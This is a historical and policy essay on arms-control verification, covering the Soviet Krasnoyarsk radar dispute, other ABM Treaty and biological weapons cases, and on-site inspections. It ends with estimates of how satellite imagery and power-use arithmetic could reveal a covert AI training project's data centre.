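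The majority's reading fitted the purpose of the rule better, but Herres made a stronger point about the seriousness of the breach when he said that one radar added little to the Soviet ability to break out of the treaty.

Even officials who thought the radar was a material breach had to explain what a formal declaration would achieve. The United States could already respond in any way the treaty allowed. According to Powell's staff, it needed the declaration only to suspend some or all of the treaty, and no agency proposed to do that. Max Kampelman, a senior State Department negotiator, called the term "magic words" that everyone would take as preparation for withdrawal. Nitze put the practical consequences at "zero" and expected the Soviets to use the Vienna Convention's dispute procedures to tie the matter up for years.

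John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, thought the existing pressure was working, because the Soviets had stopped construction and were hinting that they might demolish the radar. He also feared that the Soviet Union could build a nationwide defence more quickly than the United States if the treaty collapsed.

Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, replied that verification was worthless without compliance, and that if Reagan did not act on this case, no later president would. James Baker, then the treasury secretary, said silence would look weak. General Burns, who was to lead the American delegation at the review, mainly wanted to threaten the declaration and issue it if the Soviets refused to take the radar down. William Graham, the president's science adviser, objected to the ABM Treaty itself and hoped the prospect of unrestrained American research would scare Moscow into giving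 way.

James Miller, the budget director, asked how likely the Soviets were to demolish the radar if Reagan made the declaration. The whole case for leverage depended on the answer, but the minutes do not record one.

They record no decision either, although the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that the group had recommended a declaration. Three members of the National Security Council staff then advised Powell against one in *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*. They warned that people would ask what had changed at the radar, when nothing had, and what the United States meant to do, when it had no response ready. They added that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs might even have to tell Congress that the Chiefs did not regard the radar, in its current state, as a militarily significant violation.

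Reagan took a middle course in early August. In *National Security Decision Directive 312*, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, he told the delegation to warn the Soviets that the United States would "have to consider" declaring a material breach if they did not satisfy American concerns at the review. He also ordered the Pentagon to prepare possible responses by 1 November.

The results supported the doubters. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci*, sent to Powell late that year, listed options that included 50 more Minuteman missiles and a small missile defence. Carlucci conceded that all had drawbacks and limited military use, and that Congress was unlikely to pay for them. The Pentagon had looked at postponing the retirement of two old missile submarines, but both would run out of fuel in 1989. Carlucci called the refusal to conclude new arms treaties "a most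 fitting political response".

His department's paper also weakened the legal case for declaring a material breach. It stated that international law would let the United States exceed the treaty's limits in a proportionate response without first making that declaration.

On 18 January 1989, two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time left to change the radar's status to a material breach. The entry appears in an *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States.

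### Baffles, a joint crew and half a radar

In July 1988, while Washington argued, Moscow publicly offered what it had treated as a last resort in November 1987. Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's chief arms control official, told reporters that his government would dismantle the radar verifiably if the United States agreed to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. He no longer mentioned Thule or Fylingdales, according to the Los Angeles Times, but he still maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

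In private, however, Karpov told Burns that the Soviets recognised the radar was in the wrong location. The two were having lunch in Geneva on 24 August, the day the treaty review opened. Karpov first offered to fit the radar with baffles, electronic or physical barriers that would restrict the angle of the beam so that the radar could only track objects in space. American inspectors could check them. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov said that Moscow might have to destroy the radar, and would then expect a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the treaty. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Editorial Note* on the review follows the talks through the messages that White House staff sent Powell.

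By 30 August he had retreated, saying he had no instructions to offer demolition and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. He informally suggested that the two countries jointly run the radar as a station for tracking deep-space objects. Powell's staff decided that Burns should "just say no", because the plan would not restore the lead time that the treaty was meant to protect. Baffles would not restore it either, because the Soviets could have removed them.

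Burns had no authority to settle for less than demolition. In the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 313* (1988), dated 15 August, Reagan set the American goal of having both radar buildings demolished and their foundations blown up. He told the delegation to reject any plan that only removed equipment.

Ifft thought Karpov had missed an opportunity. If Karpov had stuck to his first hint and promised to dismantle the radar, a few approving words about the treaty should have been enough for Moscow. Washington might not have supplied them. Reagan's directive also ruled out any language suggesting that the treaty was working effectively, although by 30 August the White House was prepared to hint at such a statement in return for a Soviet commitment to dismantle the radar.

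The review ended on 31 August. The American delegation said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets demolished the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

In September Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international centre for space research, and Shevardnadze pressed the idea on Shultz in Washington. Shevardnadze asked why anyone would destroy a radar that scientists could use, and predicted that any audience would find the American position indefensible. The *Memorandum of Conversation* of their meeting, in Foreign Relations of the United States, shows that Shultz was willing to consider a research centre that replaced the radar, but not one that included it.

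At the next session, the Soviets offered to dismantle only the transmitter's antenna, according to a second *Memorandum of Conversation* in Foreign Relations of the United States. Burns answered that the transmitter and receiver buildings had to go, though the power plants and offices could stay. Over breakfast in New York on 27 September, he told Karpov that, as a rule of thumb, rebuilding the radar after any solution should take at least as long as building it from scratch. The Soviet offer fell far short of this standard because it would have left the receiver, the tallest building on the site.

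Some American officials were slightly more flexible than Reagan's directive. In *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, Nitze and Timbie told Shultz that the Soviets had to demolish the two antennas and the buildings that carried them, but did not list the foundations.

| Date | What Moscow offered | What it wanted in return |
|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | To dismantle the radar verifiably | Nine or ten more years of American adherence to the ABM Treaty |
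| 24 August 1988 | To fit baffles and admit American inspectors | No specific concession |
| 24 August 1988, as a hint | To destroy the radar | A joint statement of satisfaction with the treaty |
| 30 August 1988 | To run the radar jointly with the United States | American participation |
| September 1988 | To dismantle the transmitter's antenna and open a space research centre | American participation |

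Apart from the hint that Karpov withdrew within a week, Moscow was offering either to demolish the radar in return for large concessions or to alter it in return for small ones.

Karpov explained the Soviet reluctance at the New York breakfast, according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum for the Record* (1988). He said the Soviet Union had spent "perhaps as much as a billion rubles" on the site, the leadership wanted to recover what it could, and there was considerable opposition at home to any dismantling. He readily acknowledged that the decision to build the radar went back to Brezhnev.

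Yuri Roslyakov, another Soviet official, had told Ifft that the radar was a stupid mistake. He said the people responsible were dead and Moscow would accept no solution that humiliated Gorbachev, who was not to blame. Brezhnev and Ustinov were dead, but Marshal Ogarkov, who had insisted on the site, lived until 1994. Roslyakov also wondered whether it might suit Moscow better to settle with the next president.

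### From "dismantle" to an admission

The Soviet government handed the radar to the Academy of Sciences in October 1988 and sent experts to Geneva to argue that it could not give early warning, but the United States did not change its demand. In December, after addressing the United Nations, Gorbachev had lunch with Reagan and President-elect George Bush on Governors Island in New York. Shultz remarked that the interpreter had translated Gorbachev's word about the radar as "dismantle". Gorbachev smiled, confirmed the translation and called it another victory for Shultz, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation* in Foreign Relations of the United States.

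Five days later Bush asked at a White House briefing whether this was anything new. Reagan's aides told him that it did not appear to be, and that giving the radar to scientists would not meet American concerns.

In September 1989, Gorbachev wrote to Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the station without conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The same month, Shevardnadze met Secretary of State Baker in Wyoming and dropped the Soviet demand that a START treaty wait for an agreement on missile defence.

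On 23 October 1989, two years to the day after Gorbachev had told Shultz about the halt in construction, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the ABM Treaty. He said that it was as big as the Egyptian pyramids, and that the Soviet Union had been building it while fighting to preserve the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* adds his explanation for the delay, that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station". (The newspaper also dated the construction halt to October 1988, a year too late.)

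In Hoffman's version of the speech, Shevardnadze said that it took time for the leaders to learn "the whole truth". Hoffman calls this dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum of November 1987. The memorandum alone does not settle the matter, since it puts the word "violations" in quotation marks and reports the American charge against the radar without conceding it. Other evidence is harder to reconcile with Shevardnadze's claim. Vitaly Katayev had told his superiors in the Central Committee in December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty. Karpov, who worked for Shevardnadze, admitted in August 1988 that the radar was in the wrong place. A month later, Shevardnadze was still telling Shultz that scientists could decide whether any part of it broke the rules.

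At most, the Soviet leaders may have needed four years to agree on what to do. They had known the essential facts for much of that time.

### When the radar came down

Moscow promised in 1989 to demolish the radar, and some accounts mistakenly give that as the year of the demolition. The Los Angeles Times article of 29 May 1990 quotes an American source who said that evidence of dismantling had appeared only in recent days. By then, seven months had passed since Shevardnadze's speech.

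The end is harder to date. On 9 October 1990 the Moscow newspaper *Rabochaya Tribuna* ran an article about the demolition headlined "Hitting a Secret Installation With a Sledgehammer", and more than a hundred readers wrote in. FBIS's *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991), a US government translation, reproduces some of the letters the paper printed on 15 January 1991. One reader wanted to settle people from the Chernobyl area at the site, another wanted to build a new capital of Siberia there, and a third wanted to use it to study UFOs. A construction engineer called the dismantling a crime and asked the authorities to stop it.

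The letters show that readers thought there was still something to save that winter. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, the American government's compliance report for 1991 likewise recorded only that the Soviets had begun dismantling the radar, so the work probably finished in 1991 or later.

### Why Moscow gave way

The American evidence had achieved most of its effect by 1985. It had persuaded Congress and many outside specialists, so Soviet denials could no longer divide the Americans. But Soviet officials already knew what they were building and would have learned nothing from another photograph.

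The blocked arms treaty, START, better explains the timing. American and Soviet officials told reporters in May 1990 that Moscow was dismantling the radar to clear the way for START, and the work began just before Gorbachev arrived in Washington for a summit. Yet Moscow had kept the radar for more than a year after the Americans refused to conclude the treaty. During that time the dispute over SDI was also holding up START, so giving up the radar would not have produced a treaty. Once Shevardnadze dropped the demand for a missile-defence agreement, the radar became an obstacle that Moscow could remove by itself, and Moscow agreed to give it up that same month.

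The threat to withhold a new arms agreement could work only on a government that wanted one. It would have meant little at the end of 1983, when Soviet negotiators walked out of the nuclear arms talks. Gorbachev's change of policy was therefore necessary, but it was not enough, since he had led the country for four and a half years before his foreign minister admitted the violation.

Gorbachev also had a reason to protect the ABM Treaty, which was the one agreement that restrained SDI. As long as the radar stood, the United States had grounds to leave the treaty. He seems to have wanted START and the ABM Treaty more than a radar of modest military value, but he tried to get concessions for giving it up until he was convinced that the Americans would offer none.

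The outcome suggests that Nitze and Whitehead were right about declaring a material breach, because Moscow agreed to demolish the radar eight months after Reagan left office without declaring one. The threat of a declaration may still have had some effect, since the Los Angeles Times thought that Karpov's public offer of July 1988 was a response to the debate in the White House.

### A lawful radar near Yeniseysk

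Bush and Gorbachev signed START in July 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. In 2013 or 2014, more than a decade after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia began building a new radar near Yeniseysk, along with two others at Barnaul and Orsk.

All three started initial operation in December 2016, when the Russian defence minister announced that the country's early-warning coverage had no gaps left. They went on combat duty a year later. *Early warning*, an inventory of Russia's strategic defences, lists the Yeniseysk radar as operational in 2026. Russia closed the north-eastern gap 37 years after the Soviet government approved the first plan to do so, in September 1979.

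## What did satellite monitoring miss or leave in dispute elsewhere?

American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could have operated, but satellite monitoring was less effective elsewhere. In several other disputes over the ABM Treaty, each government could see the other's equipment but could not settle what it was for. The Soviet Union also ran a large biological weapons programme for about fifteen years before Western governments had good evidence of its scale, and that evidence came from a defector.

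### Air-defence radars on a missile-defence range

The ABM Treaty did not limit anti-aircraft defences, but Article VI(a) forbade either side to test them "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans noticed that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles as they fell towards a missile-defence test range. According to a State Department report printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the Soviets may have been using the radar as a measuring instrument, which both governments considered legal, or starting to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence.

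The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission. The Soviets denied testing any air-defence radar in this way, and the activity stopped soon afterwards. The Americans never established which explanation was right, but the question mattered much less once the tracking had ended.

In 1978 the two governments agreed on what the phrase "in an ABM mode" covered. In *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, recorded that a radar would not be considered to be tracking a missile that merely passed through its field of view. This was fair, but it made the rule harder to police, because a listening post can tell that a radar is transmitting much more easily than it can tell what the operators are doing with the echoes.

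The dispute returned under Reagan, whose administration told Congress that the Soviets had probably violated the treaty by testing air-defence and missile-defence equipment at the same time (Reagan Library, 1985). Four months later the two commissioners signed the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985). Each country promised not to launch interceptors from a test range, or long-range missiles towards it, while air-defence equipment there was operating. If an unidentified aircraft forced a country to break this rule, that country had thirty days to notify the other.

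By 1988 American officials were complaining about two practices that the text did not cover. The Soviets ran missile-defence radars during launches of anti-aircraft missiles, and they ran missile-defence and air-defence radars together with nothing in flight. In his report of March 1987, Reagan conceded that the evidence was "insufficient fully to assess compliance", but still found a probable violation because there had been so many incidents over so long a period. That inference is shaky because air-defence radars at a guarded test range may be on much of the time for ordinary reasons, and would then often overlap with missile tests by chance. The public report gives no estimate of how often this would have happened.

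### Radar parts at Gomel

The American legal case was stronger at Gomel, in Soviet Belorussia, although the equipment there was much less impressive. The Soviets had moved two types of missile-defence radar, the transportable Flat Twin and its smaller companion Pawn Shop, from the Sary-Shagan test range to an electronics plant near the city. Reagan called this a new violation of the ABM Treaty in a December 1987 message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1987).

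American officials visited the plant that month and found that the equipment was not operational, so the Soviets could argue that the radars had not been deployed. The American reply, in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, Reagan's instructions for the treaty review of August 1988, was that under the 1978 agreement a radar of a type tested for missile defence could not be deployed outside the permitted areas and test ranges for any purpose. The Soviets had built a base for the Flat Twin's pedestal, so in the American view deployment had begun.

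Under this rule, the Americans didn't have to argue about purpose, but they still had to argue about whether a pedestal base counted as a deployment. Foreign Relations of the United States records that Viktor Karpov hinted during the review that the Soviets would dismantle the Gomel radars if the two sides settled Krasnoyarsk. The review ended with neither violation corrected. The Americans wanted the radar parts cut up or crushed.

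The United States also wanted to know what had happened to another Pawn Shop radar, which it had lost track of. It asked the Soviet Union repeatedly and never got what it considered a meaningful answer. Satellites could miss where a small radar went after it left a test range, even though they could follow the construction of a very large building for years.

### The Soviet charges

The Soviet Union also had complaints, some of them older than the Krasnoyarsk radar. In October 1978 it asked about PAVE PAWS, two large phased-array radars the United States was building in Massachusetts and California, and suggested that they might help provide a base for a nationwide missile defence. The United States answered that the radars were for early warning and stood on the coasts, facing outward.

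Their 240-degree field of view weakened this answer. On a straight coast, only 180 degrees would face open sea, and the other 60 would cover land. In 1988 Reagan instructed American diplomats to reply that the treaty never mentions coverage and that a wide view reduced the number of radars needed. Both statements were true, but the word "outward" left unclear how much of a radar's view could cover land.

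It was harder to decide whether the treaty allowed the new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The United States had early-warning radars at both sites before 1972 and replaced them with large phased arrays in the 1980s. Article VI(b) restricts new early-warning radars to the edge of a country's own territory, and neither site is in the United States. American officials replied that the article applied only to radars deployed "in the future", and so exempted the old sites as well as the radars there in 1972. They added that the Soviets had claimed the same right to modernise their warning network.

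The American reading is defensible, but it stretches the treaty's wording. The treaty expressly allows each side to modernise its missile-defence systems but has no such clause for early-warning radars. At Fylingdales the new radar was a separate building, with three faces covering every direction, and the old one was to keep working until the new one was ready. The American reading fits the treaty's purpose better, because a radar in Greenland or Yorkshire is badly placed to direct a battle over the United States. Such a radar could still send interceptors early tracks of incoming warheads, and the United States upgraded both radars for missile defence after the treaty ended.

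The United States finished both radars. Michael Rühle, a NATO official, argued in Asia Times that Moscow had hoped its counter-charges would let it complete the Krasnoyarsk radar. This is plausible for the charges about Thule and Fylingdales, which Soviet officials tried to use as bargaining chips. It cannot explain the complaint about PAVE PAWS, which came eleven months before the Soviet government approved the Krasnoyarsk radar.

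The last of these disputes, over a radar at Vardø in northern Norway, reversed the roles the two governments had played over Krasnoyarsk. During the 1988 review, the Soviets complained that a new radar there was giving off signals like those of American missile-defence radars tested in the Pacific. At first Reagan's staff did not know which radar the Soviets meant. The State Department told the delegation in Geneva to leave the radar out of its reports because it was a sensitive subject.

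Russia's complaint became public in about 2000, after the United States had supplied a larger radar for the site. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty* reported that American and Norwegian officials said the radar tracked debris in orbit. A Russian general replied that a debris radar belonged near the equator, not 60 kilometres from the Russian border and close to a missile test site. Norway's defence minister would not discuss any intelligence role. Theodore Postol thought that the Russians had the better case and that the radar violated "the spirit of the ABM Treaty".

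Russia argued from the location of the new radar at Vardø, as Americans had done when they disputed the Soviet claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites. The argument cast as much doubt on the official explanation for Vardø, but it did less to prove a violation. The Vardø radar was a single steerable dish inside a dome, so the treaty's limit on large phased arrays did not apply. A radar that gathers intelligence on missile tests is also not necessarily part of a missile defence. The two governments had not settled the dispute when the treaty ended in 2002, and the radar remained in place.

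In the 1988 instructions, American officials told their delegation to reject a Soviet proposal to sort radars into types by their technical characteristics, because comparing features visible from outside would give "only ambiguous conclusions" about whether a radar was for missile defence or early warning. This reasoning was sound, but it also meant that such disputes would recur.

### A weapons programme inside ordinary laboratories

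The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing or possessing biological weapons. It provided for no inspections, and a government that suspected cheating could do little but complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme. From about 1974, much of the work was done by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes also did real medical and agricultural research. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

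American officials publicly said they suspected a violation. Reagan's 1987 report found that the Soviets had maintained an offensive programme, citing activity at "suspect" facilities and reports of research into new kinds of agent. But the administration admitted having "little knowledge" of the advanced agents the programme might include. It could not show the public evidence comparable to a photograph of the 86-metre Krasnoyarsk radar and the direction it faced.

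The Biological Weapons Convention was hard to monitor by satellite partly because it allows small quantities of dangerous microbes for vaccines and other peaceful uses, so legality depends on purpose and amount. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine or a pesticide can also grow anthrax. From above, an institute doing either kind of work looks like a group of buildings with a fence, a power supply and good ventilation. Soviet institutes could develop a weapon using only the kinds of structures found at a legitimate laboratory, and store the results in a freezer. Satellites were more useful at military sites, such as the open-air testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea, but pictures of those sites did not show what the civilian institutes were doing.

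Satellite photographs did not settle the cause of a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. That April, a military laboratory there accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Émigrés' reports of the outbreak reached the West within months, and American analysts reportedly then re-examined earlier satellite photographs and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks near the laboratory. This fit an accident at the laboratory, but it also fit the response to an ordinary epidemic. The American biologist Matthew Meselson found the meat explanation plausible through the 1980s. In the early 1990s he led a team to Sverdlovsk, where they mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

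The American government had also damaged its own credibility. The same finding in Reagan's 1987 report repeated a charge that the Soviets had supplied fungal toxins for attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Meselson and other scientists argued that the "yellow rain" collected as evidence in South-East Asia was bee droppings. People without access to secret intelligence could not easily tell that one accusation was right and the other doubtful.

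Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, the same month that Shevardnadze admitted the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal. Pasechnik could explain what the institutes were for, and Britain and the United States confronted Gorbachev with his account in 1990. Their experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied everything, even with the equipment in front of them. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the biological weapons programme in 1992. That year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States and described it in much more detail.

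### How much cheating may go unseen?

No monitoring system detects all cheating, so a government must decide how much it can accept going undetected. In the 1970s American officials asked for "adequate" verification. Sidney Graybeal, a former commissioner, told senators in 1979 that adequacy was a judgment that depended on what they thought deterrence required. If a few hundred surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, a few hidden Soviet missiles make no difference. A senator who thought the balance was more delicate would want closer monitoring of the same treaty.

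The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes this as a stricter test that emphasised on-site inspection. Paul Nitze's more practical definition, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, required the United States to be able to detect any militarily significant breach of a treaty's limits "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator any benefit.

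Let *D* be the time from the start of a violation to its detection, *R* the time needed for an effective response, and *S* the time until the violation gives a real military advantage. Nitze's test is then

*D* + *R* < *S*.

American monitoring detected the Krasnoyarsk radar in time for a response, since even the earliest forecast completion date was four years away. It did not give timely warning of the Soviet biological programme, which could produce weapons long before Pasechnik defected.

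Nitze's standard is less strict than its reputation suggests. Like "adequate" verification, it allows small violations to go unnoticed, and it does not require inspectors if satellites can detect violations quickly enough. It also assumes that a useful response exists. In a later paper on treaty compliance, Ifft called responses "probably the weakest aspect" of verification, and the failed American search for a military response to Krasnoyarsk supports this view.

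People's choice of standard also tended to follow their general opinion of arms control. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that Nixon, Ford and Carter had reported excellent Soviet compliance with the agreements of the 1970s, and that Reagan rejected this "on the basis of the same evidence". SIPRI's point is fair for the older disputes but not for Krasnoyarsk, where the evidence was new. The missile-defence radars that crews could set up within months are a case in between. In 1979 the State Department reported that they were "clearly not mobile" and so did not break the treaty's ban on mobile systems. By 1987 Reagan was calling the same family of equipment a potential violation.

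### The commission before and after 1981

In its first years the Standing Consultative Commission did much of what its founders had hoped. It dealt with both the ABM Treaty and its companion, the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of offensive missile launchers. By 1979 the United States had raised eight questions with the Commission, and most had ended with an explanation or a change in Soviet behaviour.

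In 1973, satellites detected the Soviets digging new silos at several missile bases, which would have been illegal if the silos were for missiles. The Soviets said they were underground control posts. American intelligence gradually confirmed this, and the United States closed the matter in 1977. In 1976, the Soviets fell behind in dismantling old launchers and admitted it before the Americans could complain. They accepted a demand to begin no more sea trials of submarines with replacement missiles until they had caught up.

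The United States also made concessions. During construction work, its crews had been covering missile silos with shelters of about 2,700 square feet, and the Soviets objected that these blocked their satellites' view. The United States said the shelters were for bad weather. It cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

The privacy of the commission's discussions helped, as the two governments had intended, but the commission could not fix a badly drafted rule. The Interim Agreement forbade converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the negotiators had never agreed on what "heavy" meant. When the Soviets deployed a much larger "light" missile, the SS-19, the commissioners discussed the issue without result and left it to the SALT II negotiators, who wrote a definition.

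After 1981 the commission became less useful. Jerry Everard, in *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration*, writes that its role was "heavily downplayed" during Reagan's first term, while public accusations of cheating made private discussion harder. It made no progress on Krasnoyarsk in 1983. It did produce two agreements in June 1985, including the one on air-defence radars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. But by 1988 the Americans were trying to avoid its second meeting of the year. They had answered the Soviet question about PAVE PAWS with technical data in 1978, but ten years later Reagan instructed the delegation not to provide any.

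American policy explains only part of the decline. Most of the successes of the 1970s required only small steps, such as turning off a radar or taking down a shelter. Demolishing the Krasnoyarsk radar meant writing off an expensive building and admitting to years of false statements. The commission also depended on both governments wanting to keep the agreements it served. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 1984 that Reagan was accusing Moscow of breaking treaties that the United States had refused to ratify, including SALT II.

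The commission kept meeting after the Soviet Union dissolved. In August 1997 it ended its 55th session with an agreement on how to distinguish defences against long-range missiles, which the treaty limited, from defences against shorter-range missiles, which it did not, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997) reports. The agreement never took effect.

### Inspectors on the ground

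The obvious way to settle disputes about what a building contained was to go inside. The Soviet Union had resisted such inspections for decades, but in *Verification*, the Soviet diplomats Kokeyev and Androsov (1990) trace its first official proposal for them to a draft disarmament treaty of March 1928. At that time the United States refused to tolerate foreign inspectors. After 1945 the positions reversed. Moscow rejected Eisenhower's 1955 plan for mutual flights over each other's territory, partly because the photographs would have helped American bombers find their targets. In the diplomats' account, Western insistence on inspection then turned Soviet suspicion into "a stable bias" that lasted until the mid-1980s.

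Gorbachev abandoned Soviet opposition to on-site inspection. In 1986 the Soviet Union accepted inspections of large military exercises in Europe. The INF Treaty of December 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, went much further. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, and inspectors checked the lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. For years afterwards, inspectors could return to listed sites at short notice.

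Under the treaty, American inspectors also kept a permanent post outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals. The factory had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. Satellite images could not reliably show which missile was in a closed container, but inspectors at the gate could measure the container and look inside.

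START, signed in July 1991, applied similar methods to long-range weapons. It provided for about a dozen kinds of inspection, including counts of the warheads on individual missiles, and required both sides to share the data that missiles transmit in test flights. According to a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2020), the INF and START treaties were designed from the start for effective verification, with limits matched to what the United States could monitor. Some early evidence suggests the approach worked. In a December 1988 message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1988), Reagan said the Soviets had resolved or were resolving the INF violations he had raised, unlike the other violations.

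Inspectors could also miss things, because they went mainly to places on the lists. The United States had wanted the right to inspect suspect sites anywhere in the Soviet Union, but dropped the demand in 1987 when it realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type that the Soviet Union was destroying under the INF Treaty. Moscow said it had handed them over before signing the treaty. Neither satellites nor inspectors had alerted Washington. A year later, Bush (1991) was still reporting on the missiles in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*.

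### What made a violation easy to catch

The Krasnoyarsk radar was an unusually easy target. The table sets it beside two violations that were harder to follow or prove.

| Feature | Krasnoyarsk radar | Gomel radars | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | No | No, work could be done in ordinary laboratories |
| Fixed | Yes | No, crews could move them | The buildings were, the microbes were not |
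| Slow to build | Years | Months | A working plant could switch quickly |
| Distinctive in shape | Yes | Yes, when in the open | No |
| Forbidden by place | Yes, unless for tracking satellites or verification | Yes | No, forbidden everywhere but only for some purposes |

Construction at Krasnoyarsk was so slow that the Americans could miss its start and still have years to find the radar before it was finished. The radar stayed in one place and had a familiar design, so they could follow the work and identify it from the outside.

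Because the ABM Treaty restricted where radars could be located, a photograph of a radar could be evidence of a violation. The restriction was enough to support a charge over two small radars at Gomel, even though they did not work. It was weaker in the Krasnoyarsk case because the treaty made an exception for space-tracking radars.

Some of these features come from the technology, but negotiators can also choose what to limit. Graybeal told the senators that in about 1966 American planners had switched from trying to limit missiles to trying to limit launchers, because satellites could count silos. This choice made the agreements of the 1970s possible. It also left both sides free to keep uncounted missiles in storage and put more warheads on each missile, and neither government could check those numbers until both were willing to let inspectors in.

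## What would a secret AI project show to outside observers?

An agreement to limit advanced AI would need an equivalent of the missile silo, something large that each side can count from outside the other's territory. Most proposals focus on data centres and the chips inside them. Training a large AI model means running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting it. This takes thousands of AI accelerators, specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, working together for weeks or months. The chips need a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine, calls such computing resources "moderately transparent" because data centres and their power sources are visible.

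### From operations to megawatts

Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, is counted in operations, roughly single additions or multiplications. Suppose a covert AI project, one that a government or company hides because an agreement forbids it or requires it to be declared, wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is 8.64 million seconds, so its computers must manage

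10²⁶ / (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, well below its rated maximum, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The project therefore needs about 29,000 of them. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the server and network, they draw about 40 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses a similar figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 chips, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20 to 40 per cent, according to a rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group measures data centres from satellite pictures and public records.

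The totals would be different for other chips. The table uses speeds from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) and assumes every chip does useful work at the same fraction of its rated speed.

| Chip | Speed compared with an H100 | Chips needed | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Nvidia B200, a newer chip | 2.5 | 11,600 | 24 MW |
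| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 38,000 | 61 MW |

The B200 figure is 1.2 kilowatts for the chip itself, multiplied by 1.74, Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the equipment. The Huawei figure is based on the ratio of power to computing speed at Horinger, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, with a capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s. It could finish the example run in 36 days. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, is the largest in the world. It has about 14 times Horinger's capacity and could finish the run in two and a half days if the work spread perfectly over all its chips. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about equal to Horinger's today.

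Forty megawatts is not unusual among ordinary data centres either. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 1,000 facilities in China with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, or about 24 megawatts each on average. It puts American capacity at 56 gigawatts. The example project would need a data centre somewhat larger than the Chinese average.

### Buildings and cooling plant

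According to Epoch AI, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in a satellite picture. They are cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite show land clearing and new buildings. Commercial pictures with pixels of 30 centimetres or less show the fans on each cooling unit, which let analysts estimate the power of the computers:

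computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time.

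The method depends on recognising the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres are even harder to assess. They can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips but have no obvious fans outside, the main visible sign of an AI data centre, even though Amazon has no reason to hide them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as computers pack more power into the same space.

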